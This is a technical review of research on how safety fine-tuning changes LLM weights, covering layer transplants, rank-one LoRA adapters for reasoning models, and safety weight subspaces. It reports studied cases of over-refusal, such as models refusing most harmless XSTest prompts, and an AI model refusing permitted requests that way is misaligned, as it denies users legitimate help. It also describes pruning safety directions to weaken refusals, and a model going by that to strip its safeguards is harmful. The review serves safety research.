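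Weng and colleagues' measurements point to late layers. The final quarter of the network contributed a median of 64 per cent of the MLP push towards refusal in the instruct models, compared with 23 per cent in the base models, which is about what an even spread would give. The MLP push grew in all six pairs that they measured on identical inputs, but its distribution over depth varied. Their score depends on output words, so it may miss a refusal signal that middle layers produce in another form and late layers then turn into words. Such a signal would reconcile the two studies, but neither tests for it directly.

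### Blocks that do not add up

In the second pair, the blocks recovered far more together than the sum of what each recovered alone, so they did not contribute independently. On TwinPrompt, the eight blocks produced 3 refusals in total when moved one at a time and 21 when moved together. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17.

A threshold could explain this. Suppose a refusal needs a push of 5 and each block supplies 2. One or two blocks produce no refusals, but any three do. A researcher who tested the blocks one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

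Zong and colleagues put more weight on the opposite effect, in which adding an aligned block lowers the number of refusals. This happened in five of the six searches. In the first pair, refusals on TwinPrompt rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 when the last block, layers 0 to 3, was added. In the second pair, refusals on SGXSTest fell from 8 to 4 with the seventh block. Such drops are plausible because training adjusted all the donor's layers together, so a block may work badly when its neighbours lack the matching changes.

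But several of the drops in the refusal count are only one or two refusals, and the search procedure makes drops more likely. Each step keeps the highest of several noisy counts, so the recorded count tends to be too high by chance. The last step has only one candidate, so its count lacks this upward bias. In the 100-prompt check, the count rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61, a drop that chance could easily produce. The gains from combining blocks are much larger than the losses.

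If many blocks have to act together, wide transplants should work better than narrow ones, and Shin and Hwang's experiment fits this. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,000 English safety examples and other copies on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, which made those copies less safe. In one test, they replaced layers 8 to 27 of each language model with the same layers of the English safety model. Averaged over the four languages, the unsafe rate fell from 53.9 to 31.5 per cent according to one judge model and from 37.8 to 21.2 per cent according to another. The safety model itself scored 24.2 and 16.0 per cent, so replacing 20 of the 32 layers closed about three-quarters of the gap.

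Shin and Hwang also chose layers automatically, based on how much each kind of training had changed them. Choosing the attention and MLP parts separately was no better than choosing whole layers, with average unsafe rates of 31.4 and 19.3 per cent compared with 31.4 and 18.7 per cent.

Swapping in weights also cannot provide safety that the safety model lacks. When Shin and Hwang repeated the work with Qwen3-8B, the first judge rated 75.8 per cent of the safety model's Swahili responses unsafe, and the swap had no benefit in that language.

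### Over-refusal comes across too

The over-refusal that came with the first pair's MLP weights appeared again in the larger check, where the hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. It probably came from the donor, RealSafe-R1-7B. Zhang and colleagues report that this model fully refuses 88.8 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 8.4 per cent for the model it started from. Its safety training used only harmful prompts, so nothing in the loss discouraged refusing safe ones. Its average score on five general benchmarks hardly changed, from 55.7 to 56.0, so a capability average can miss even severe over-refusal.

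The transplant was somewhat more selective than the donor, since it recovered 61 per cent of the wanted refusals in the larger check and 33 per cent of the unwanted ones. Copying fewer blocks may improve selectivity further. On TwinPrompt, the best five blocks produced 21 harmful refusals and 5 harmless ones, compared with 19 and 11 for all seven. But Zong and colleagues selected those blocks on the same 30 harmful prompts used for the reported result.

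The 100-prompt check is inconclusive because it used one order of blocks for the harmful prompts and another for the harmless ones. The hybrid that refused 64 harmful prompts is therefore a different model from the six-block hybrid in the over-refusal results. Layers 8 to 11 came first in both orders, and the hybrid with only those layers moved refused 13 harmful prompts and 1 harmless one. Zong and colleagues did not test any hybrid on mathematics or coding, so their only evidence about side effects is the over-refusal results.

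### How safety training changes MLP weights

Transplants can identify weights that matter without explaining what they do. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, propose a mechanism based on the change itself, ΔW = W_after − W_before, in the first MLP matrix of a layer. Any such change is a sum of rank-one parts:

ΔW x = σ₁u₁(v₁·x) + σ₂u₂(v₂·x) + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and the sizes σ are ordered from largest to smallest. Every term has the same form as the rank-one update α b (a·x).

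Jain and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language whose inputs combine an operation with an object. Whether an input is safe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless when the object is a cycle and harmful when it is a bomb. Safety training taught the models to output a null token for unsafe combinations and still follow instructions for safe ones. The resulting weight change, ΔW, had almost no effect on safe inputs and a larger effect on unsafe ones, through a few leading terms. Its output directions lay mostly outside the range of outputs that the old matrix could produce. Unsafe inputs therefore produced activations outside that range, and the two kinds of input formed separate clusters.

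The first matrix in an MLP has more outputs than inputs, so even a random output direction would lie mostly outside its range. Jain and colleagues therefore compared the result with the change from ordinary instruction training, much less of which lay outside the range.

They also scaled the weight change by a factor α, using W_before + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 moved the clusters further apart. After supervised fine-tuning, raising α above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs. A transplant is the same operation with α set to 1 in some matrices and 0 in the rest.

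This mechanism would suit a rank-one adapter well, but the evidence comes mostly from small models, and the weight analysis concentrates on the last two layers, where the clusters were clearest. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and output directions in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but they compared pretrained models with chat models, so ΔW again includes the effects of instruction training. The selectivity may also depend on having safe examples in the training data. RealSafe-R1-7B was trained without any, and transferring its MLP weights also transferred over-refusal.

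In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons, the entries of the wide vector inside the MLP. They compared instruction-tuned and safety-trained versions of Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions. As the instruction-tuned model generated text, they replaced the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, about 3 to 6 per cent of the total, with those from the safety-trained model at every token. On the main benchmark, this recovered between 81 per cent (Gemma) and 102 per cent (Llama-2) of the improvement in harm scores from safety training.

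Randomly chosen neurons, matched in number in each layer, had no effect. Zong and colleagues' transplants lack such a control. However, Chen and colleagues' result cannot settle how MLPs compare with attention, because their safety training changed only the MLPs. The safer model also had to process every prompt in full to supply the activations.

The neurons that mattered most for safety overlapped heavily with those for helpfulness, and much less with those for reasoning. Chen and colleagues replaced the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons in the safety-trained models with those from models trained for helpfulness. The responses became more helpful and less safe in all three models, and the reverse swap had the opposite effect. The vector b in a rank-one update to an up projection has one entry for each neuron in its layer. An update that makes a model safer may therefore make it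 less helpful through the same neurons, unless the input vector a keeps the update inactive on harmless prompts.

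## Training rank-one safety adapters on reasoning models

Transplants and activation swaps reuse changes from earlier training, so they don't show what would happen if a developer trained only a few directions in a few layers from the start. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on reasoning models, which can lose a lot of ability when trained to refuse.

### The safety tax

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually build one by further training a model that already follows instructions, which tends to weaken its refusals. Another round of safety training can restore them. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this safety training reduces reasoning ability.

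Their main model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained all its weights for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They compared two datasets: DirectRefusal, which they compiled and Xue and Mirzasoleiman later used, and SafeChain, which gives each question a long chain of thought.

The table shows percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and MATH500 is a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The unsafe rate comes from 1,000 prompts in BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions.

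| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated unsafe responses, but the model reasoned worse than it had before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered reasoning scores by only 7 points on average but left nearly a third of the responses unsafe. DirectRefusal also lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points in each of two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models.

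Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax. The idea is older: *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it to work on an "alignment tax" by Askell and colleagues in 2021. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition. If J(θ) is the reasoning score of a model with weights θ, and θ₀ are the weights before safety training, the change is

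Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and the tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative.

This definition covers any cause of a lower score. The model may have lost ability, started refusing exam questions, or stopped thinking at length, since every DirectRefusal example has a one-line thought. Huang and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. They concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but all their runs trained every weight in the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that training every weight caused the trade-off.

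### Full training against LoRA

Xue and Mirzasoleiman posted the first version of their paper in July 2025 and later revised it, adding another model and a theory. The revised version covers three reasoning models "distilled" from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek trained smaller existing models on text written by its large reasoning model. Two are Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the third is a Llama model with 8 billion.

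Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained each model on DirectRefusal in two ways, saving and testing a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each epoch. Full training changed every weight and ran for five epochs. LoRA training ran for ten epochs and, unless stated otherwise, added a rank-one update to each of the three MLP projections in every layer.

The main safety test is StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate typical usage policies. The safety score is the share of responses that Llama-Guard-3-8B classifies as safe. A second test on BeaverTails gave the same pattern, though this test is easier to pass because the questions in DirectRefusal also come from BeaverTails. The reasoning tests are AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, along with their more strictly checked versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The model answered each question eight times, and its score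 is the average share of correct answers.

The results appear as plots, with few exact figures. Full training made the models safe but clearly lowered their accuracy. With LoRA, the 14B model was about as safe as with full training and slightly less accurate than the original model on every benchmark. The best LoRA checkpoints of the 7B model were more accurate than the original on every benchmark, but their safety scores were about 0.03 lower on average than with full training. On StrongREJECT, a difference of 0.03 means nine or ten more unsafe responses.

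Judging from the batch sizes in the appendix, LoRA took twice as many update steps as full training on the 14B model and four times as many on the 7B model, so shorter training doesn't explain why it preserved reasoning. A more serious objection is that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each step, for every run (0.00005). Full training at a lower rate might have produced the same refusals with less loss of reasoning, and checkpoints one epoch apart would miss a good compromise early in the run. The experiments therefore show that LoRA avoids most of the loss under these settings, but not how small the loss from full training could become.

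### The stable rank of the full update

Xue and Mirzasoleiman give evidence from the weights for their suspicion about full training. For the 14B model, they subtracted the original weights from the fully trained ones and calculated the stable rank of the difference. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of its rank-one parts, from largest to smallest, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

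A matrix with four parts of equal size has a stable rank of 4. If the sizes are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/9, or about 1.3, although the ordinary rank is still 4. Parts much smaller than the largest therefore add little to the stable rank.

For most layers, the weight change from full training had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer that full training alters many directions that refusal doesn't need, and that altering some of them interferes with reasoning.

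The reported stable ranks alone do not rule out a single strong refusal direction accompanied by many small, scattered changes. For example, a change with one singular value of 10 and 5,000 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of (100 + 5,000)/100 = 51, which is within the reported range. The LoRA runs can test whether the small changes do harm, because LoRA's rank limit excludes most of them.

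### Comparing checkpoints

Each training run produces several checkpoints that differ in both safety and accuracy, so runs have no single score to compare. Xue and Mirzasoleiman use the Pareto frontier, the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint from the same run beats. One checkpoint beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

In an invented example, four checkpoints have safety and accuracy scores of 0.80 and 0.60 after epoch 2, 0.93 and 0.58 after epoch 5, 0.90 and 0.55 after epoch 7, and 0.97 and 0.52 after epoch 10. The epoch 7 checkpoint is not on the frontier because the epoch 5 checkpoint beats it on both measures. The other three form the frontier, because moving from one to another always lowers either safety or accuracy. One configuration is better than another if its frontier lies closer to the corner of the plot where both scores are high.

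A frontier drawn from several checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so eight attempts at each give 240 answers, and the standard error of a score could be as large as 3 percentage points. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would on average score about 1.5 standard errors above its true level, and the best of five about 1.2. This gives LoRA, with its ten checkpoints, a slight advantage over full training with five, though far too little to explain a safety tax as large as the one Huang and colleagues found. The 7B model's improvement over the original may also be due to chance. The remaining experiments compare LoRA runs of equal length, so neither run has this advantage, but the scores are still noisy.

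### How high a rank

All the experiments that narrow down the recipe use the 14B model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied LoRA to the MLPs and varied the rank from 1 to 64. Accuracy at the last checkpoint generally fell as the rank rose, though only a little between ranks 1 and 8. The safety score dropped noticeably between ranks 4 and 64, and full training was safer than rank 64. Rank one had the best safety-accuracy frontier on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.

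They suggest that intermediate ranks may be harder to optimise, but the drop in safety could also come from LoRA's scaling factor, α/r. With α fixed at 16, this factor is 16 at rank 1, 4 at rank 4 and 0.25 at rank 64. A rank-64 update adds more parts together, but if these parts are of similar size and point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the rank. The total change would then be about eight times smaller than at rank 1, and the model might have learned less refusal as a result.

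This explanation cannot account for the accuracy results. A smaller change should have preserved reasoning, but accuracy fell as rank increased. The fall is therefore better evidence that additional directions damage reasoning. An experiment that adjusted α along with the rank would separate the effect of additional directions from the effect of a smaller change.

### Which matrices

Applying LoRA to both the attention matrices and the MLPs gave about the same frontier as applying it to the MLPs alone, so the attention updates were unnecessary once the MLPs were updated. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left testing attention updates alone for future work, so this result does not show that they would fail.

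They then trained rank-one updates on one MLP projection at a time. Training only the up projection often worked as well as training all three, and it worked better on the two programming benchmarks. The gate projection did worse, and the down projection did noticeably worse. The number of trained weights cannot explain the difference, because a rank-one update has 18,944 weights in each projection.

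Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave the reason open. One possible reason the down projection is a poor choice is that a rank-one update there can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The gate is harder to explain, because it reads the same input as the up projection and has the same shape. An update to the gate passes through the smooth function s and is then multiplied by the up values, which can be positive or negative, so the same change to a gate can raise a neuron's output for one token and lower it for another. An update to the up projection is instead multiplied by the gate values. With the function that Qwen models use, these are either positive or only slightly negative, so the update's effect on a neuron keeps a more consistent sign. That may make the up projection easier to train, but these experiments did not test this.

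### Which layers

Finally, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained rank-one updates to the up projections of only 16 of the 48 layers. They compared early layers (5 to 20), middle layers (17 to 32) and late layers (25 to 40). Training the middle layers matched training all 48 on AIME and GPQA, and did slightly worse on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The early and late layers gave noticeably worse trade-offs between safety and capability.

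This is the smallest configuration they tested. It has 303,104 trained parameters, a ninth of the roughly 2.73 million in the default recipe, which covers three projections in 48 layers. At two bytes per parameter, the safety adapter would fit in about 600 kilobytes.

The three sets overlap, so the comparison provides only limited evidence about location. Half of the late set, layers 25 to 32, also belongs to the middle set, as do four layers of the early set. Only layers 21 to 24 are unique to the middle set. The result might mean that these four layers are especially useful, but it might equally mean that the best adapter needs a combination of layers found only in the middle set, or that updates to layers 5 to 16 and 33 to 40 do some harm. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not train the first four layers or the last eight in this comparison, except in the run that used every layer.

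The block that did best in Zong and colleagues' transplants doesn't explain the result either. Layers 8 to 11 of a 28-layer network correspond in relative depth to roughly layers 15 to 21 of a 48-layer one. Most of those layers are in both the early and the middle sets, yet one set did clearly worse than the other. Either the useful depth differs between the two Qwen-based models, or the best layers for training refusals are not the best ones for transplanting them.

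### A linear model of forgetting

The revised version includes a theory of why full training damages reasoning and LoRA doesn't. It replaces the language model with linear regression, in which a single matrix W turns an input into a prediction. A base task stands for reasoning, and a fine-tuning task stands for refusal.

Each task has a subspace V, which contains the input directions that matter for it, and a target matrix Θ, which gives the right answers. An input is

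x = z + ξ

where z is a random signal inside V, with variance s² in each direction, and ξ is random noise outside V, with variance σ² in each direction. The correct output is zᵀΘ, so the noise should have no effect. The model predicts xᵀW, and its expected squared error is

L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖P⊥W‖²

Here P keeps the part of a matrix that reads from V, P⊥ keeps the remainder, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the signal. The second is the error from noise, which any weight that reads from outside V adds to the prediction.

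The model starts with W = Θ_base, which solves the base task perfectly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman scale the two tasks so that s²‖Θ‖² equals the same constant C for both, which is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. They also make three assumptions:

- The subspaces V_base and V_ft are at right angles, where "ft" stands for fine-tuning.
- The noise in each task is very weak compared with the signal in the other.
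- Learning even the weakest part of the fine-tuning task reduces the loss more than removing the largest source of noise.

The first theorem shows that full training, run until the loss reaches its minimum, gives W = Θ_ft. The model then has no error on refusal, but its base loss is at least C, so it has completely forgotten the base task. The second term of the loss causes this. The refusal data contain only noise in the directions that the base task uses, so the weights that read from those directions only add error. Nothing constrains full training to keep these weights, so it removes them all.

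The second theorem gives the cost of too low a rank. It uses the intrinsic dimension of a matrix, which has the same formula as the stable rank. If d_ft is the intrinsic dimension of Θ_ft, a LoRA update of rank r leaves a fine-tuning loss of at least

C · max(0, 1 − r/d_ft)

A rank-one update would therefore leave at least 90 per cent of C if the refusal task had an intrinsic dimension of 10.

The third theorem covers the case in which the rank is high enough. Let r_ft be the ordinary rank of Θ_ft. If r is at least r_ft, the best LoRA update brings the fine-tuning loss close to zero, and

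L_base ≤ C · (r − r_ft)/d_base + a small remainder

where d_base is the intrinsic dimension of the base task. The best update uses r_ft of its rank-one parts to learn refusal. Any parts left over reduce the loss further by cancelling the largest remaining source of noise, which is the strongest direction of the base task, then the next strongest, and so on. Low rank protects the base task because it leaves nothing over for this.

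Suppose refusal has r_ft = 1 and the developer chooses r = 4, leaving three parts over. The damage depends on how evenly the base task spreads over its directions. The table gives the loss as a share of C and ignores the small remainder.

| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Base loss with one part left over (r = 2) | Upper bound with three parts left over (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 250% |
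| 15.5 | 6.5% | 19% |
| 118.5 | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The middle column is exact because the strongest direction accounts for 1/d_base of the squared size of Θ_base. With an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, nearly the whole task lies in one direction, so a single spare part destroys most of it. The bound of 250 per cent for three parts is useless here, since the loss cannot exceed C by more than the remainder. With an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the same three parts do almost no damage. At r = 1 there are no spare parts, so the base task survives in all three cases.

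The theory fits the main pattern in the 14B experiments. Rank one was enough for safety, and reasoning accuracy fell slowly as rank increased, as it should if reasoning draws on many directions. The theory doesn't predict the drop in safety at rank 64, because it implies that the fine-tuning loss should stay near zero at every rank above r_ft.

### How much the theory assumes

The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that the subspaces are at right angles. This lets an update learn refusal by reading only from directions that carry no reasoning signal, so reasoning is unaffected. In a language model, both kinds of input consist of ordinary language. If the two tasks shared a direction v but needed different outputs for it, any model that learned the right output for refusal would give the wrong one for reasoning, even if the update were rank one. The theorems show what follows if refusal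 and reasoning occupy separate directions, but whether they do in real models has to be tested empirically.

A less obvious problem is that the first theorem describes training run to convergence, while the real runs lasted five epochs. The appendix to the revised version gives the formula for gradient descent. At each step, the error on refusal shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ηs_ft², where η is the learning rate, and the base weights shrink by the factor 1 − 2ησ_ft². If the noise variance is a thousandth of the signal variance and the learning rate makes the first factor 0.5, the second factor is 0.9995. After 20 steps, the error on refusal is then about a millionth of its original size, while the base weights are still at 99 per cent of theirs.

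In this example, stopping once the model had learned to refuse would preserve almost all of its performance on the base task, even with full training. The weak noise that keeps LoRA's losses small also makes forgetting slow, at least when the two signals are of similar strength. The theory explains why full training would eventually erase the base task, but not why a few epochs on DirectRefusal reduce reasoning performance so much. Real networks must lose reasoning through a faster mechanism, such as directions shared by refusal and reasoning, or a learned tendency to refuse and think briefly.

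The theory also covers a single matrix, whereas the smallest real adapter has 16 rank-one updates in successive layers. That adapter's success therefore does not show that refusal has r_ft = 1.

### Where LoRA did not work

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also report that LoRA gave no good trade-off between safety and capability on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. One possible reason, based on the third theorem, is that if a small model's abilities depend on a few dominant directions, any rank beyond what refusal needs does substantial harm to those abilities. Another, based on the second theorem, is that refusal might need a higher rank in such a model. With only one case, we can't tell whether either explanation is right or whether the failure had an ordinary cause, such as unsuitable training settings.

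The lack of reasoning training is probably not itself the cause of the failure. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared full training with LoRA on three instruction-following models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses as training data. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts, and its column gives the percentage that succeeded. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

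| Model | WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full training | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full training | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
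| Mistral-7B, full training | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 |

LoRA kept nearly all of the original ability in Qwen and Llama, and most of it in Mistral. The LoRA models were also somewhat less safe than the fully trained ones, as with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 7B model. This independent result supports the broad claim that LoRA reduces the safety tax, and makes Qwen2-1.5B's small size a more likely explanation for its result than its kind of training. Mou and colleagues also found that LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, so LoRA's smaller loss of ability does not simply reflect a smaller change to the weights.

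The study does not replicate the rank-one recipe, because its main runs used rank 8 and it did not single out the up projections or the middle layers. Mou and colleagues found that rank had only slight effects, with very high ranks weakening safety and very low ranks reducing general capability somewhat more. The safety finding matches the 14B results, but the capability finding conflicts with them.

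When Mou and colleagues mixed 12,000 harmless, general-purpose examples into the fine-tuning data, the fully trained Llama scored 63.4 on MMLU instead of 9.3, but the share of WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded rose from 0.1 to 15.3 per cent. These results are consistent with the linear model, in which full training erases the base task only because the fine-tuning data contain no signal from it, and adding general-purpose examples restores that signal.

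### Untested cases and over-refusal

The comparisons of rank, projection and layer used only one 14-billion-parameter model and one dataset with a fixed form of refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not repeat the layer test on the Llama-based model, so the preference for the middle third of layers may be specific to one network. They also tested safety only with direct requests, not jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues tested jailbreaks but also trained on them, so their results do not show how well a model trained only on direct requests would resist jailbreaks.

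There is also no direct comparison between rank-one adapters on attention and on the MLPs. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety, including distilled DeepSeek models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with LoRA on the query and value matrices alone. However, it uses rank 32 and different data, so it cannot replace that comparison.

The most important missing test is for over-refusal. DirectRefusal contains no harmless requests that would discourage it, and Mou and colleagues' full-training results show how severe it can be. Their models scored 9.3 and 6.3 per cent on MMLU, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent. Lost knowledge alone cannot explain scores that low, so the models must have failed to choose an option on many questions. When Mou and colleagues read the responses, they found that the models frequently refused harmless instructions.

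The LoRA models in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments clearly answer mathematics, science and programming questions, or their accuracy would have collapsed. But those questions look nothing like harmful requests. The results are therefore evidence that a rank-one adapter preserves reasoning ability, but only weak evidence that the model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A capability average can hide severe over-refusal, as it did for RealSafe-R1-7B. Testing for over-refusal is practical, since *ThinkSafe* includes the safe XSTest prompts in its evaluation of models from the same DeepSeek series.

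## Whether safety has a weight subspace of its own

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory assumes that refusal and reasoning occupy orthogonal directions. Several groups have looked for such a separation in the weights of real models and disagree about whether it exists. Most study safety in general rather than refusal alone, and call general capability "utility".

### Subspaces and overlap

The searches use singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into rank-one parts like those Jain and colleagues found in weight changes. Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a size σ, called a singular value. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions.

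Suppose a matrix with three outputs is the sum of two parts. The first has size 3 and output direction (1, 0, 0), and the second has size 1 and output direction (0, 1, 0). The matrix's squared entries add up to 3² + 1² = 10, which researchers call its energy. The first part contributes 9 of the 10, so the one-dimensional subspace along (1, 0, 0) captures 90 per cent of the energy. Projecting the matrix onto that subspace keeps the first part and drops the second.

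To compare two subspaces, a researcher describes each by unit vectors at right angles to one another, takes the dot product of every vector in one set with every vector in the other, and computes

overlap = (sum of the squared dot products) / (dimension of the smaller subspace)

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. For example, if one subspace is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the dot products are 1, 0, 0 and 0.6. Their squares add up to 1.36, and dividing by 2, the dimension of each subspace, gives an overlap of 0.68. This is barely above chance, because the expected overlap of two random subspaces is the larger dimension divided by the dimension of the whole space, here 2/3. For two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the expected overlap is only 0.024.

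### Subtracting utility from safety

The best-known evidence for separation comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, who studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight w by

importance = |w · ∂loss/∂w|

which estimates how much the loss would change without that weight. They calculated one score on refusals of 420 harmful instructions and another on answers to ordinary instructions. For directions, they ran each layer on the same two kinds of text and applied SVD to its outputs, treating the largest output directions as the important ones.

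They then discarded from the safety set whatever also mattered for ordinary answers. This left less than 3 per cent of the weights or, counted as directions, fewer than 100 of 4,096 (about 2.5 per cent). Disabling these greatly weakened refusals, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact 7-billion-parameter model. Guessing would score about 0.375, because several of the tests offer only two options, so a score of 0.5 is a loss of about two-fifths of the accuracy above chance. In one setting, accuracy stayed at 0.58.

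This method subtracts the overlap first, so the region it finds is separate by construction. The informative result is that this region still matters for refusal. Without the subtraction, disabling only the most important safety direction in each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38, about chance. The strongest safety directions are therefore also essential for ordinary language.

Wei and colleagues also measured how much the top 100 safety directions overlap with the top 100 utility directions in each matrix. The overlap was lower in the MLPs than in attention, which fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that MLP updates are enough.

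Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, turned the subtraction into a score for choosing where to train. They applied SVD to each weight matrix and gave every output direction u the score

score = (share of u inside the safety subspace) − (share of u inside the utility subspace)

Both subspaces have 128 dimensions and come from layer outputs, as in Wei and colleagues' method. A direction with shares of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.1, while one with 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.4. Gu and colleagues started LoRA training from the highest-scoring directions and set their sizes to zero so that the model's behaviour was unchanged at first.

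They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ReFAT, CAT and CB, three existing methods of training an adapter against jailbreaks. In the table, a jailbreak counts as successful if any of ten sampled replies is harmful. The general score averages conversation, instruction following, mathematics and willingness to answer the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Training method | Starting directions | Jailbreak success | General score |
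|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.1% | 82.2 |
| ReFAT | Ordinary LoRA | 12.3% | 80.5 |
| ReFAT | Safety-critical | 9.7% | 82.2 |
| ReFAT | Random | 10.6% | 80.9 |
| CAT | Ordinary LoRA | 19.1% | 56.6 |
| CAT | Safety-critical | 10.2% | 76.8 |
| CAT | Random | unclear | 76.4 |
| CB | Ordinary LoRA | 2.6% | 78.7 |
| CB | Safety-critical | 2.5% | 82.1 |

The safety-critical directions restored most of the lost capability and reduced over-refusal. With CB, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model failed to answer fell from 16 to 4 per cent. But the results with random directions weaken the case for a special subspace. With CAT, random singular vectors of the same matrices raised the general score by 19.8 points, compared with 20.3 for the safety-critical directions, so nearly all of the improvement came from how the adapter was set up. The choice of directions mattered more with ReFAT,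 where the safety-critical directions raised the score by 1.7 points and random ones by 0.4. The safety figures for CAT with random directions are identical to those for another variant on every jailbreak, which is probably a copying error.

The starting directions do not confine training with ReFAT and CAT either. Their adapters have 640 megabytes of trainable parameters, the size of complete rank-128 updates to every matrix, so training can rotate the directions as well as change their sizes.

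When Gu and colleagues enlarged the set of harmful prompts used for scoring, only 60 per cent of the top directions stayed the same, yet the new set worked almost as well. This suggests that many sets of directions would work. Rank mattered more than the choice of directions. With ReFAT, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 17.3 per cent at rank 8 to 9.7 per cent at rank 128. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found rank one sufficient for direct requests, but the ReFAT results suggest that resisting jailbreaks may need a higher rank.

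### Filtering a safety update

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, make the stronger claim that models have a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general capability. They start with a safety vector, the weight difference between a safer and a less safe version of a model. They run the safer model on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals, apply SVD to each layer's standardised outputs, and project the safety vector onto the leading output directions. Adding the projected vector to a fine-tuned model is meant to restore its safety.

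An entropy measure sets the number of directions for each matrix. If pᵢ is the share of the energy in direction i, then

H(r) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ)

and the program keeps the smallest r for which H(r)/H(n) exceeds a threshold η, where n is the total number of directions. Take singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their shares of the energy are 0.75 and three times 0.083. The first direction has three-quarters of the energy but only 26 per cent of the entropy. A threshold of 0.5 keeps two directions, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps all four.

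The measure thus gives small components a lot of weight, so the resulting subspace may not be very small. At η = 0.9, the share of directions kept in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differed by more than 30 per cent between two attention matrices. If that means percentage points, one matrix kept over 30 per cent of its directions, so its "low-rank" subspace was far from rank one.

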